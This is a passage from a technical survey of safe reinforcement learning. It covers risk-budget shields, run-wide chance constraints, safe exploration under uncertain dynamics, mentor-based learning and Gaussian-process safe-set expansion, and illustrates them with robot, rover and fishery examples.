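The allowance is a continuous number, so adding it to the state gives even a five-state MDP infinitely many states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore train a neural network on the enlarged problem with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The network proposes the allowances and an ordered pair of actions. The filter uses the first action if its risk is within the allowance. If only the second action's risk is within the allowance, the filter mixes the two, giving the first as much probability as the allowance permits. Pairs are enough because every extreme point of the set of permitted action probabilities mixes at most two actions.

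They tested the method in six environments:

| Environment | States | Risk limit | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour Bomb, first version | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour Bomb, second version | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge Crossing, first version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Bridge Crossing, second version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
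| Pacman | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty and fails if it uses the fast download setting more than 20 times. In Colour Bomb, it looks for coloured zones on a grid while avoiding bombs. In Bridge Crossing, it has to reach the far side of a lava field, and 4% of its moves go in an unintended direction. In Pacman, it collects coins in a maze with one ghost. The filter ignores the coins' positions because they don't affect safety, but more than 100,000 states remain.

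The filtered agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in all six environments. In both versions of Colour Bomb and Bridge Crossing, it earned close to the maximum reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unfiltered PPO agent, but much more slowly in Bridge Crossing, because the unfiltered agent could head straight for the goal while the filtered one had to find a safer route over the bridge or around the lava.

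Two standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning, CPO and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, learned to stay within the limits but earned much less reward. The very strict limits may explain part of the gap. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5, CPO found roughly the best policy in media streaming and the first version of Colour Bomb, though far more slowly than the filtered agent. The penalty method did not converge in either.

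Unlike a classical shield, this filter needs correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. If the true chance of a slip at Ledge were 0.02 instead of 0.01, two crossings would carry a risk of about 2%, and the filter would still allow them.

### Filters that remember the run

Heck and colleagues keep the original actions and give the filter a memory of the run instead. Because the agent declares nothing, the filter needs an assumption about the branches the run did not take.

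Their optimistic filter assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other branches. For each action so far, it multiplies the increase in risk over the safest action by the probability of the path that led there. It allows a new action if the total stays within the risk limit minus the minimal failure probability at the start. Otherwise it substitutes one of the safest actions.

This filter leaves every policy that meets the limit unchanged, but its safety guarantee is weak. The choices it allows along any single run match those of some policy that meets the limit. However, different runs may match different policies, so the combined policy can exceed the limit.

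In the crossing example, a robot that crosses whenever the filter allows it fails with a probability of about 1.5%, even though the limit is 1%. The first crossing adds 0.005 to the total and the second adds 0.99 × 0.005, so the filter blocks a third crossing if the first two were smooth. But a robot that slips on its first crossing and recovers is on a path with a probability of only 0.005. Each further crossing then adds at most 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, and these amounts shrink so quickly that the total never reaches 0.01, so the filter lets this robot keep crossing until it crashes.

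The pessimistic filter assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other branches. It tracks how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible policy, and permits risky actions only once that margin is large enough. It enforces the limit for every agent, and intervenes only if the choices so far are compatible with some policy that breaks the limit. The second property is weak because such a policy is usually easy to find. In the crossing example, the worst policy crosses forever. Staying at Base does not increase the margin, because the robot could still cross forever later, so the filter blocks every crossing.

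### Choosing some branches in advance

A designer can do better by deciding where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues call a safe filter saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. The two-branch example has many such filters. One allows the risky action only at Left and another only at Right. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 at Left and 0.7 at Right. With each filter, the designer makes a fixed division of the allowance on the agent's behalf.

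Saturated filters always exist, but the existence proof doesn't show how to compute one in general. Heck and colleagues approximate them using records of what the agent has tried to do. They start with a filter that allows only the safest actions and go through the recorded choices one by one, adding a choice only if the most dangerous policy the new filter would allow still meets the limit. Every filter along the way is safe, and the sequence approaches a saturated filter. The order matters because early additions can use up risk that later, more useful choices would need.

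The offline version works from existing logs. The online version starts with no data and updates the filter after each episode, using the choices the agent proposed. It therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time but can allow it from the next episode on.

Heck and colleagues prove that the seemingly more efficient approach of updating the filter immediately and letting the agent go ahead can break the limit, even though every updated filter is safe on its own. In the two-branch example, the filter initially allows only cautious actions. If the run goes Left and the agent proposes the risky action, the update allows it, because allowing it at Left alone gives a failure probability of 0.5. If the run goes Right, the update starts from the same initial filter and allows the risky action there for the same reason. An agent that proposes the risky action on both branches therefore always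 fails.

Updating between episodes avoids this because the same filter applies to every branch of an episode. If the first episode went Left, the next filter allows the risky action at Left and blocks it at Right. A designer who adds any kind of learning to a filter should check when the changes take effect.

### How much the memory helps

The slippery corridor described earlier shows how these filters differ. In the table, each pair of figures gives the probability of failure followed by the share of actions allowed. The figures for the online and optimistic filters come from simulations.

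| Agent | Risk limit | Classical filter | Online filter | Optimistic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% |
| Greedy | 10% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.4% | 10.1%, 20.9% |
| Greedy | 20% | 0%, 2.0% | 12.5%, 93.6% | 12.5%, about 100% |
| Timid | 10% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 40.6% | 10.0%, 40.8% |
| Random | 10% | 0%, 11.6% | 9.8%, 15.3% | 73.2%, about 100% |
| Random | 20% | 0%, 11.6% | 19.9%, 19.0% | 72.9%, about 100% |

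With a risk limit of 10%, the online filter let the greedy agent take ten times as many of its chosen actions as the classical filter did, and the agent used the whole limit. The pessimistic filter did no better than the classical one. The optimistic filter worked well for the greedy and timid agents but was nearly useless for the random agent, which fails 73.3% of the time without a filter. A random agent spreads its runs over so many paths that each path has a tiny probability, so no single run uses up the limit.

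Memory did not always let a filter allow more actions. In the power-management task, the online filter allowed no more of the timid agent's actions than the classical filter did. With the random agent and a 5% limit, it allowed 83.1% of actions, while a memoryless filter built from the same kind of records allowed 98.9% and still met the limit. The memoryless filter applies each decision to every visit to a state, so it needs fewer examples. In the first drone task, with the greedy agent and a 20% limit, the online filter allowed more actions than the memoryless one, 53.8% compared with 23.9%.

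The online filter needed moderate computing resources. It handled about 700 to 1,800 decisions per second on a single processor core, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical filter, and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. It slows down in longer episodes because it has to process longer histories.

### The best policy under a whole-run limit

If the designer knows the model and the task, they can compute the best policy directly instead of filtering a learning agent. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem over a fixed number of steps and shows that an optimal policy can choose at random between two deterministic policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Besides the current state and the time, each deterministic policy needs only one bit of memory, which records whether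 the run has already failed.

The method adds a penalty λ to the cost when a run first fails. With the extra bit in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP that the backward recursion can solve. A higher penalty produces a safer policy with a higher cost, so the algorithm searches for the right penalty by bisection. The search usually yields one policy that is slightly too risky and one that is safer than necessary. If their respective probabilities of staying safe are V₁ and V₂ and the target is α, the controller meets the target exactly by choosing the safer policy with probability (α − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁).

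Suppose the crossing robot has ten opportunities to cross in each job. Each crossing earns one point and carries a risk of 0.005, so the best policy is to cross every time if the penalty is below 200 points and never to cross if it is higher. Ten crossings carry a risk of 4.9%. To meet a limit of 1%, the robot therefore crosses ten times on about 20% of jobs and stays at Base on the rest.

This policy earns an average of 2 points per job, the most any policy can earn at this limit. But each ten-crossing job carries almost five times the permitted risk. Crossing exactly twice on every job earns 1.995 points and keeps every job within the permitted risk.

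### When failing pays

The extra bit changes what the controller does after a failure. Once a run has failed, it can't violate the limit any further, so the optimal policy minimises cost and ignores safety for the remaining steps.

Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated vehicle that must avoid a restricted area with probability 0.9. An older method, which penalizes every step in the restricted area, makes the vehicle leave as soon as possible after entering. The optimal policy lets it continue through the area, which lowers the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

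In a second example, a fishery has to keep its stock above 13 units for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. The optimal policy catches 130 units on average, compared with 122 for the older method, partly because it fishes out what remains when a collapse looks likely. The older method has a similar flaw, since it drives the population to collapse near the end, when few steps remain to be penalised.

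Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They consider the formulation suitable for tasks that restart many times from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once a run has violated it. Risk allowances call for the same caution, because after a failure the allowance is 1 and no longer restricts what the agent does. If a failed robot can still do damage, the designer needs a separate rule for its behavior after failure.

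In June 2026, Schmid and several of the same co-authors proposed a remedy in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. They argue that the cost of failed runs is irrelevant when failure is catastrophic, so an airline, for example, should not count the fuel it saves when a plane crashes. Their controller minimises the cost of safe runs only, while meeting the limit on failure.

In one simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Under the new policy, it always tried to deliver. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

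Under the new objective, the controller has to include the cost so far in the state, because whether that cost counts is not known until the run ends. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* proves that adding this cost and a record of past failure to the state is enough to turn the problem into a constrained MDP with the same optimal policies.

The formulation gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, so it can exclude high-cost safe runs as well as failed ones, as long as the safe runs it counts still make up the required share. This removes the incentive to fail at low cost, but also any reason to keep costs down on the excluded runs. If a failed run can cause further damage, such as by crashing into a crowd instead of an empty field, the designer still has to account for that damage somewhere in the model.

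### Doing without a known model

The methods so far require a model of how the system can fail. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a critic, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. Its algorithm, ProSh, attaches a budget to each state and limits the expected discounted cost of a run.

The agent proposes a probability and a risk budget for each action. The filter first raises any budget that is below the critic's risk estimate for that action. If the average budget then exceeds the current budget, the filter shifts probability to the safest action, the one with the lowest estimate, until the average is within the current budget. If the current budget is below even the lowest estimate, the filter takes the safest action.

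Because the agent has no model with which to divide its budget freely among next states, ProSh gives each one its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. For the crossing robot, suppose a crash costs 1, the critic is exact and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.01 at Ledge becomes 0.005 at Base or 0.505 at Slide. The robot can cross once more, and then its budget is zero. The known-model method leaves slightly more at Base because it doesn't have to give Slide a surplus.

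ProSh differs from methods that subtract past costs from a budget and forbid any run from exceeding it. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli give an example in which the expected cost may be at most 0.5 and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One action leads to a run that costs more than 0.5, so a cap on every run would forbid it, even though the policy's expected cost is within the limit.

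The guarantee is weaker than the one for a known model. ProSh keeps the expected discounted cost below a bound throughout training, but the bound depends on the critic's error. The bound is close to the intended budget when the critic is accurate, but may be far above it when the critic has not yet learned about a danger. The proof that filtering preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments. In the experiments, ProSh exceeded its cost limits much less than the methods it was compared with, even early in training.

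Even with a perfect critic, ProSh limits only the discounted cost, which can stay low for a robot that is certain to crash eventually.

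## Exploring when the dynamics are uncertain

An agent that starts without a model has to learn the dynamics by acting, and it may learn of a danger only by running into it. Most exploration algorithms with proven guarantees make this worse by sending the agent wherever it has the least data. R-MAX, a standard algorithm from 2002, assumes that any action the agent has not tried often enough earns the highest possible reward. In the crossing example, an R-MAX robot would keep crossing until it had seen what follows from Slide. It would then aim to try the actions at Crash, and would remain there.

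The proofs that many exploration algorithms learn efficiently assume ergodicity, which Moldovan and Abbeel define as the property that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. If every mistake can be undone, trying everything is a sound way to learn. If some mistakes are permanent, trying everything is unsafe, and it can also trap the agent where it can't visit the rest of the environment, so the guarantee of efficient learning fails too.

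### Safety as a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a constraint. The agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs that might be the true one. It follows an outbound policy until an operator recalls it at a time T, and then it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if there is a single return policy for which

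E_β[ Pr(the agent reaches home after the recall) ] ≥ δ,

where E_β averages over the belief. Here δ is a probability of success, so δ = 0.98 corresponds to a risk of 0.02. Requiring certainty would be too strict for most machines, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break them.

The definition doesn't require a failure set. Any state from which the agent can't get home counts against the policy, even the harmless pit beside Base that a perfect filter would let the robot enter. But damage the robot causes doesn't count against the policy if the robot can still drive home. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method also accepts other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a given set of states.

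Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the recall time. For convenience, the chance of recall is assumed to be constant at each step, so the return probability is an average over early and late recalls. Suppose the crossing robot knows its MDP exactly, crosses at every opportunity and faces a 1% chance of recall at each step. It gets home with probability about 0.86, so its policy is safe at level 0.85, even though the robot would be certain to crash if it were never recalled.

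### Two ways to misread a belief

In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's three counterexamples, the dynamics are known, and repeated visits turn a harmless state into a deadly one. The other two involve uncertain dynamics, and each shows that a natural shortcut fails.

In the first, an agent goes from its start S to a state B. The way back leads through U in one possible world and through L in the other, and each world has probability 0.5. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so if a wrong choice is permanent, a return policy through either U or L succeeds with probability 0.5. Checking each world separately would give a return probability of 1, because a way back exists in both. This is why the definition requires one return policy for the whole belief. If the agent could turn back after a wrong choice, a single policy that tries U and then L would work in both worlds.

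The second shortcut is to average the worlds into one MDP and plan in that. Suppose the robot may enter a pit with a ramp. In one world, climbing the ramp always works, and in the other it never does. In the averaged MDP, each attempt works half the time, so a robot that keeps trying gets out with probability 1.

| Attempts at the ramp | True chance of getting out | Chance in the averaged MDP |
|---|---|---|
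| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 1 |

The averaged MDP treats the true dynamics as if they were drawn again at each attempt, although they were drawn only once and stay fixed. The average is therefore exact for a single attempt but introduces errors when the robot makes repeated attempts.

Averaging can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the rock is equally likely to be firm or loose, and the crossing robot always recovers from Slide on firm rock and always crashes on loose rock. A robot that keeps crossing forever then crashes with probability 0.5. In the averaged MDP, which is the original crossing example, it is certain to crash. So a designer can't assume that averaging always overstates the danger or always understates it.

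Planners that learn their own models can make a similar mistake about outcomes instead of worlds. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that use only the mean of the predicted next state. Its "mean trap" theorem constructs two environments with the same mean predictions, only one of which contains an outcome that the agent can't undo. Such a planner chooses the same route in both because it can't distinguish them. Suppose an episode lasts 100 time units, a crossing takes 20, a safe detour takes 40, and half of all crossings in the dangerous environment get stuck. Taking the detour wastes 20 units in the harmless environment, and crossing wastes 20 on average in the dangerous one, so no planner that uses only the mean can avoid both losses.

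### Why the exact constraint is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working with their definition exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Their proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula such as (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

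The reduction encodes the formula as a route from the agent's current state, S, to its home, D. Each clause has three states, one for each of its terms, and the agent must choose one of them to pass through. It can leave that state only if the term is true; otherwise it is stuck there permanently. Under the belief, all assignments of true and false to the formula's variables are equally likely.

A route through A in the first clause and "not A" in the second never works, because the two can't both be true. A route can succeed only if its terms are consistent, in which case some assignment of values makes them all true and satisfies the formula. With k variables, each assignment has probability 2^−k, so the agent can get home with probability at least 2^−k exactly when the formula has a solution.

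Strictly, this shows that it is hard to check one given outbound policy, which goes from D to S and waits there. An agent that never left D would be safe whatever the formula. The stated theorem is about whether any safe policy exists, and it follows if the agent has to leave D on its first step and the recall comes right afterwards.

The problem is hard because the dynamics are uncertain. In a 2011 workshop paper on the same problem, Moldovan and Abbeel observe that it becomes a linear program once the transition probabilities are known. The reduction also depends on correlation, since the value of A affects every state in which A appears. But a designer can't simply assume the correlations away, because they let an agent use what it observes in a harmless place to learn about a dangerous one before going there.

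### A penalty for uncertainty

The way round the hardness result is to enforce a stricter constraint that is easy to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel go back to the averaged MDP and charge the agent a penalty each time it uses an uncertain transition. If p denotes the averaged transition probabilities, the term added to the reward is

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

with the sum running over the next states s′. It measures how far the true probabilities are expected to fall short of their averages, so it is zero for a known transition and negative for an uncertain one. Their theorem covers any total reward that lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, such as a reward of 1 for getting home. For every policy, the value in the averaged MDP with the penalties is at most the true expected value under the belief.

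In the ramp example, one of the two outcomes (getting out or staying in the pit) has a true probability of 0 in each world but an average probability of 0.5. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.5, so each attempt lowers the bound by 0.5. In the averaged MDP the robot needs two attempts on average, so the bound on its return probability is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The bound is valid, since the true probability is 0.5, but useless in this case.

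The bound is loose because the proof assumes the worst about the next states. The exact correction multiplies each deviation in probability by the value of the state it leads to, in the world where the deviation occurs. That value depends on the policy and the world, so the proof replaces it with 1 where the deviation is negative and 0 where it is positive. For the ramp, the exact correction is 0.25 per attempt, which gives the correct value of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid-world experiments.

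The constraint now involves only ordinary planning problems, and the algorithm solves two of them:

1. Find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home. This gives a lower bound v(s) on the return probability from every state.
2. Find the outbound policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to keeping the expected value of v at the recall, minus the penalties incurred on the way, at or above δ.

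The first step is a standard MDP and the second is a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves both. The algorithm can solve them separately because the return policy affects the second problem only through v. The best outbound policy usually randomises, which made the agent wander in practice, so the algorithm picks the safest of the actions the policy might take. It then updates the belief and plans again.

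### Whether the guarantee survives replanning

Each plan meets the level δ, but the agent takes only the plan's first action before replanning. The algorithm also makes the agent's current state the new home each time. After the first few steps, the constraint no longer covers the return to base, only the return to the state where the agent last planned.

This causes no problem when δ = 1, because an agent that is certain to be able to undo each step can undo them all in turn and return to its starting state. For any lower δ, this reasoning can fail. Even if the agent could undo each step with probability 0.98, adding up the 0.02 risks would give a bound of 1 on the probability of failure after 50 steps, which guarantees nothing.

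The crossing robot that makes a new plan each time it is at Base has the same problem. Every plan can be safe at level 0.99, yet the robot is certain to crash eventually.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), whose own method expands a set of states known to be safe, describes Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantees as holding "at every time step". That is a fair description, but it promises less than it appears to. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, point out that an agent which is only probably safe at each step will take a dangerous action sooner or later if training goes on long enough. (This assumes that the risk per step doesn't shrink towards zero fast enough.)

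The trouble comes from giving each new plan a fresh allowance of risk, not from learning. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, its updated estimate of the return probability equals the original one. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) treats replanning with known dynamics by requiring each plan to preserve the remaining probability of safety, so that this probability stays constant in expectation. The same idea would suit exploration if the designer fixed the home state at the start and carried the unused risk from plan to plan, as the filter with risk allowances does. Such guarantees were slow to arrive even in control engineering. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) reported that no stochastic predictive controller was known to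 rigorously enforce a whole-run limit.

### Grid worlds and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm in 2012 on maps of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can always move down, but it can climb only one level at a time, so it can get trapped in a deep enough hole. When it reaches a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, and it earns a bonus for moves that reveal more of the map.

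In one map, moving east would prevent the agent from returning for just one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. With δ = 1, the agent did not move east despite much higher bonuses in that direction, but with a sufficiently low δ it did. The doubled penalty made the agent more cautious than necessary. In another map, the agent first classified a move as unsafe, then made it after seeing more of the terrain and finding a way back. An explorer based on R-MAX got stuck before it had seen the whole map.

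The larger experiment simulated a rover on a real patch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. Radio signals take so long that a rover could drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrived, so it has to judge the terrain itself. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Its belief about the heights came from orbital images, and it could measure nearby squares more accurately than distant ones. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. Progress was the reduction in entropy, a measure of the rover's uncertainty about the heights.

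| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even at the strictest of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without a constraint. The unconstrained rover soon drove into a crater that it couldn't climb out of and spent the rest of the run there. The constraint kept the rover out of such places in the other runs, so it had more steps in which to see something new. Loosening the constraint let the rover cover more ground, until the constraint was too loose to keep it from getting trapped. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

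A constraint based on the averaged MDP did as badly as no constraint, even at a level of 0.98, so the ramp example reflects a real problem. The safe explorer also uncovered a larger share of the map than the unconstrained ones in randomly generated grid worlds. The Mars figures come from a single area, though, and they measure coverage, not how often a rover planning at level 0.70 would be lost over 15,000 steps.

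### What recent guarantees require

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives stronger guarantees when transition probabilities are unknown, but each method requires the designer to supply information the agent could not have learned safely on its own.

One option is to use data to narrow down the dynamics. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) use sampled transitions to construct a set of possible probabilities for each action, which contains the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. They then compute risks as if an opponent picked the worst probabilities from each set, and use these risks in a filter with a risk budget. With the chosen confidence, the agent stays within its risk limit both during and after learning. They prove that the filter allows every policy that is safe against all the opponent's possible choices, so it becomes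 less restrictive with more data.

The samples must come from a source such as a simulator or past operation. Suppose the crossing robot's designer knows everything except the chance of a slip at Ledge, and wants 95% confidence that the risk of one crossing is at most 1%. The designer must then show that the slip probability, which is actually 0.01, is at most 0.02. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is commonly used to build such intervals, the designer needs to observe about 18,400 crossings, which would wreck about 92 robots on the real site. With an exact binomial interval, the designer needs only about 800 crossings, which would wreck about four.

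Brorholt and colleagues instead collect the data during training and recompute the filter as the estimates improve. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. For each action, the data give a range of possible risks. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust filter uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic filter uses the lower one and allows it.

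With no data on Ledge, a robust filter has to assume that a slip could be very likely, so it blocks crossing. The robot then never gathers the data that would change the filter's estimate. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that an overly cautious filter can stop exploration altogether. An optimistic filter lets the robot cross and learn, but nobody has yet measured the risk of crossing.

Another option is to supply a policy that is already safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent explore until doing so might exceed a cost budget d, then hands control to the safe policy. At each step t, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. The agent may take the action only if the total is below d. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's bound,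 the estimate uses an average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty.

With high probability, SOOPER meets the constraint in every training episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known constants, a reset after each episode, and a model whose uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics. Simulated practice runs end whenever the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives only the return that policy is guaranteed to earn, so it learns to do without the safe policy. Wendl and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot system. Like ProSh, SOOPER limits only the expected discounted cost, not the probability of failure.

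Several theoretical papers prove that an algorithm stays within its cost limit in every episode. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) needs to run a known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) requires the safe policy to stay below the limit by some margin, and its bound on the reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to that margin. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy its planning stage produces is safe as long as the confidence bounds on costs and transitions hold.

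In this literature, an algorithm with "zero violation" may still cause failures. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) traces such results to the assumptions that the damage in one step is bounded and that the safe policy has known slack. Together, these assumptions let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. Suppose a robot can stay at Base at no risk, and its failure probability must not exceed 1% per episode. If it runs an untested policy with probability 1% in each episode and otherwise stays at Base, it meets this limit even if the untested policy is certain to crash. The algorithm therefore never violates the limit, though it may wreck a robot about once every hundred episodes.

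Roderick and colleagues aim for safety over a single endless run with no resets. Their agent starts with a small set of safe actions and a measure of how similar different actions are, so the designer has to know in advance which actions behave alike. They give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a low rope before trying a high one. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy has a polynomial bound.

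### Traps with nothing known to be safe

Without any such knowledge, no guarantee is possible even for the first step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guessing.

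Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer program could describe. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action leads to much higher reward, so it has to keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability one, the agent is either eventually destroyed or eventually stops having opportunities that would destroy it with at least some fixed probability, provided that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. For a capable agent, losing those opportunities would mean a great loss of power over its surroundings.

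A destroyed agent can still count as optimal under this definition, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, because in a trap every policy does equally badly. The result is an argument against that standard of optimality more than against learning. A designer can avoid the result by accepting a less ambitious goal.

Cohen and colleagues propose one such goal, which is to do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent leaves exploration to the mentor, consults the mentor more often when there is more to learn, and in the limit stops needing help. Plaut and colleagues prove a result of this kind for MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets, where mistakes can be permanent. In a new state, their agent takes its default action if the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks the mentor. The key assumption is that an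 action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as good in similar states.

A safety guarantee has to limit the total risk of catastrophe, not just the average risk per step. If an agent runs for T steps with a catastrophe probability of 1/√T at each, the average risk goes to zero as T grows. But over 10,000 steps, the agent would face a separate 1% risk at every step, making catastrophe almost certain. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore bounds the total risk. Plaut and colleagues build on this approach. As T grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

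The agent may have to ask many questions. The bound on their number over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and more than 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar two states are. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor crosses at every opportunity, the agent will too.

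Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor but give the agent an action that is always safe. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm commits only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that committing is harmful. If the situations all come from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round compared with the best possible choices goes to zero.

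They also prove that some caution is necessary. An algorithm that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss when very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help an agent that never sees anything familiar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all equally far from the known case, and committing either earns 1 point every time or loses 999 every time. An agent that never commits gives up 1,000 points if committing was good, but the only way to find out is to commit at least once, which loses 999 points if it was bad.

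## Expanding a safe set from measurements

An agent needs some prior knowledge of its surroundings to take even one step safely, but a few safe states named by the designer may be enough if nearby states tend to be similar. The agent can then measure conditions where it is, work out which neighbouring states must also be safe, move to one of them and measure again.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause, turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic. It doesn't know the failure set, which contains every state whose safety measure r(s) is below a threshold h. For a rover, r might be the height of the ground above water. The agent can measure r only in states it visits, and the measurements are noisy.

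### Three conditions for adding a state

SafeMDP estimates r with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the values at nearby states as correlated. The model gives every state, including unvisited ones, a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. SafeMDP uses μ and σ to compute a range, μ ± √β σ, where a larger β means more caution. It intersects each new range with the earlier ones, so a state's range never widens. The resulting range runs from l(s) to u(s).

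The algorithm adds a state s to the current safe set if s meets three conditions:

- **Safe:** some state s′ in the current set has l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the states, and L is the smoothness bound (or Lipschitz constant), the most that r can change per unit of distance.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads from the current set to s.
- **Returnable:** the agent can get from s back to the current set, in any number of steps, by passing only through states that meet the first condition.

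Two operators express the conditions on movement. If f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from s, then

- R_reach(X) is X together with every state f(s′, a) for s′ in X
- R_ret(Y, X) is X together with every state s in Y that has an action with f(s, a) in X

X is the old safe set, and Y is the set of states that meet the safety condition. Applying R_ret repeatedly until nothing changes gives all the states from which the agent can return to X through Y. The new safe set contains the states in Y that are also in both R_reach(X) and this returnable set.

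The failure states are unknown in SafeMDP, so it has to work outwards from where the agent starts, unlike the deletion procedure for a known MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer, which defines safety over a belief, solves a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it separates the unknown (which states are safe) from the known (where the agent can go).

### One expansion, cell by cell

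For example, a rover drives on a tidal flat with six cells in a row. Cells less than 1 m above the water flood, so h = 1. The designer knows that neighbouring cells differ in height by at most 1 m, so L = 1. The rover can stay where it is or make the moves in the table. It can drive down the loose slope from D to E but can't climb back up.

| Cell | True height | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | to B |
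| B | 3.2 m | to A or C |
| C | 3.2 m | to B or D |
| D | 2.7 m | to C or E |
| E | 1.7 m | to F |
| F | 0.8 m | to A |

The rover is given the moves but not the heights, and it starts with the safe set {A, B}. For simplicity, suppose each measurement is accurate to within 0.2 m and the ranges for unmeasured cells come only from the smoothness bound.

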